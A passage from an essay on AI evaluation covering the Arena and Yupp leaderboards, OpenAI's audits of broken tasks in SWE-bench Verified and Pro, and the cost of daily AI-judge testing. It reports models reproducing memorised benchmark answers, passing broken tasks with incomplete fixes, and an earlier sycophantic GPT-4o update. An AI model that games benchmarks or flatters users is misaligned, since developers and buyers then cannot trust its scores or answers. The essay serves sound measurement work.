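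The payments and the service are documented, but any influence on Arena's decisions is conjecture. The rankings provide little evidence either way. Claude models have led Arena's agent rankings, and Anthropic isn't among the three firms named in the press release. But those firms are named only as examples, so Anthropic may be a customer too.

Yupp tried a similar business, opening to the public in June 2025 and closing within a year. It let people compare answers from many models for free and gave them credits for saying which answer they preferred. In an announcement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), co-founder Pankaj Gupta said that one person's feedback might be unreliable but that millions of people's would give developers a powerful signal. *Investing in Yupp*, a page by a16z crypto, one of Yupp's investors, promised a "credibly neutral marketplace" in which nobody could manipulate the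 results.

Yupp had raised $33 million from 45 investors. Infinity Compliance reports that Gupta still decided to close it and return the remaining money. Telecom Live's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why* says Yupp closed because it could not find enough demand for its product, and gives 15 April 2026 as the last day for users to download their data.

Arena and Yupp both claimed to be neutral, so neutrality can't explain why only Arena survived. Arena had been publishing rankings for two years when Yupp opened, and developers were already quoting them. Developers may have seen little point in paying for a second ranking that their customers didn't recognise. That would favour the established test whatever its faults, but two companies are too few to show this effect. Yupp may also have failed for other reasons, such as the cost of rewarding its users.

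### Better evidence is often private

Outsiders who distrust votes and benchmarks usually can't replace them with evidence from real use, because the logs belong to developers. WildChat is public, but its conversations are from 2023 and 2024. In 2025, privacy rules kept even Anthropic's engineers from reading many users' conversations. Such rules would restrict outsiders more, as most users would want.

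Companies also have a commercial reason to keep good tests to themselves. Wang's (2026) opinion piece for TechRadar, *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, presents in-house evaluation as a new way to get ahead of competitors. It is not a survey of what companies do, but if he is right, a firm that develops a better test has a reason not to publish it, and buyers will go on comparing models with the public tests.

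The shortage of experts affects both companies and outsiders. For GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, specialists write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI considers this approach increasingly necessary but says it takes a lot of resources. An academic group without OpenAI's money would find it harder, and its experts would also need time away from their normal jobs.

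### OpenAI's attempt to replace SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how much work it takes to replace a flawed test, even for a company with as much money as OpenAI. OpenAI has a strong reason to want accurate scores because it uses coding benchmarks in its safety framework as well as in its product announcements.

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Each problem comes from a fault that someone reported in one of 12 public Python projects and the project's programmers later fixed. The model gets the report and the old code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Some tests check the repair, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

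OpenAI soon found problems in SWE-bench that no one could reasonably solve, because the description was vague or the tests demanded one particular solution. In 2024 it had experienced programmers examine 1,699 problems. Three people reviewed each one independently, making about 5,100 reviews in total, and they kept 500 problems, which became SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI doubted the new version for two reasons. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which might mean that models had stopped improving or that the remaining problems were faulty. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI thought almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had learned of the setting from a later version of the software.

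OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, describes the resulting audit. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an older model, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%):** one required a function with the exact name "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. A correct fix that used another name failed.
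- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%):** one description covered a single fault, but the tests also checked the repairs for two others.
- **Other faults (5.1%).**

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. If all 82 were impossible and the other 418 were sound, a model that hadn't memorized answers could score at most 83.6%. The best score was already within three points of that. In that case, further gains might come mainly from models remembering the answers.

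OpenAI tested whether models had memorized the problems by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each one, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some problems. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them to the other models, so OpenAI had another model check the serious cases for leaks. The published examples are convincing. In one, Gemini reproduced a problem's description and its fix from little more than the problem's identification number.

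OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It had run the same memory check on Pro and found fewer and milder cases, but it hadn't yet checked in the same way whether Pro's tests were fair.

When OpenAI audited the replacement, Pro, it found many of the same faults. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July, estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation OpenAI had made five months earlier. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI presents the audit as a follow-up to its first and doesn't say that the rise in scores prompted it.

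An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. Agents inspected the code and ran the tests several times before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so both figures exclude any faults there.

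A model can pass a broken task. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound ones, so at least 56 of the tasks it passed were broken. By the engineers' count, at least 105 were. The model may have passed some of these by guessing well what the hidden tests required. It may have passed others with incomplete fixes, because some tests checked too little to catch them. The engineers named tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all Pro tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

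The first audit was unlikely to find such lenient tests because it examined only problems that o3 had often failed. An AI company has more reason to investigate its model's failures than its successes. An independent auditor would have had less reason to start with the failures, though OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing evidence that its own model had memorised answers.

OpenAI ran both audits and mentions no outside funding, so it presumably paid for them. It doesn't give the costs, but if each review took an hour at $100, the programmers' work would have cost about $510,000 for the selection in 2024, at least $83,000 for the first audit and $143,000 for the second. These sums are small for OpenAI, but few academic groups could spend that much to check someone else's benchmark. The filter in the second audit saved about 2,200 human reviews, so audits like this may become more common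 as agents get better at them.

Other organisations had also put work into SWE-Bench Pro. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, set up its own version of the test, reproduced OpenAI's score for GPT-5.4 and charted models' progress on a public dashboard. The center also repaired faults in Harbor, the general-purpose software it used to run the test. Those repairs will be useful for other benchmarks, but the scores now need a warning.

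In July, OpenAI called for new benchmarks written by experienced programmers specifically to test models, instead of adapted from old repairs. It didn't recommend a third benchmark. Epoch still lists SWE-bench Verified but labels it "Flawed", which seems a reasonable compromise. Anyone can still use the old scores to compare models over time, and readers know not to take a two-point gain seriously.

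### When a cheap test is the better choice

Some faulty tests are worth keeping because they are cheap enough to run every day. At the prices assumed earlier, an AI judge could grade 1,000 of an assistant's answers every day for about $5,500 a year, while having experts grade 1,000 answers once a year would cost about $4,200.

Suppose an update lowers the share of good answers from 80% to 75%. With a judge that passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, the measured share would fall from 76% to 72.5%. Both figures are too low, and so is the measured decline, but this hardly matters to a developer who needs to know that something has broken. A drop of 3.5 points would look suspicious after one day and be unmistakable within a week. If the update could come at any time, the experts would find the problem an average of six months after it.

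Programmers have long run software tests after every change, even though the tests can't prove that a program is correct. Nubank's quick simulations caught a badly configured server, a fault that an evaluator can notice without an expert panel. Anthropic's 2025 promise to test quality continuously on the servers that users reach follows the same reasoning.

Repetition doesn't help if the test can't detect the fault. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, and running its other tests every hour wouldn't have supplied one. An update can also change the judge's error rates. If bad answers become more persuasive and the judge passes 34% of them instead of 20%, its pass rate after the update is

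0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.34 = 76%,

exactly what it was before. The judge would report the same figure every day while one more answer in every 20 was bad.

A few human labels would reveal this. Halving the daily test to 500 answers would save about $2,700 a year, enough for experts to check 55 answers a month. They should check answers that the judge has passed, because those include the failures it missed. The share of passed answers that are bad rose from about 5% before the update to about 11% after it, and the developer would probably notice the difference within about three months of these checks.
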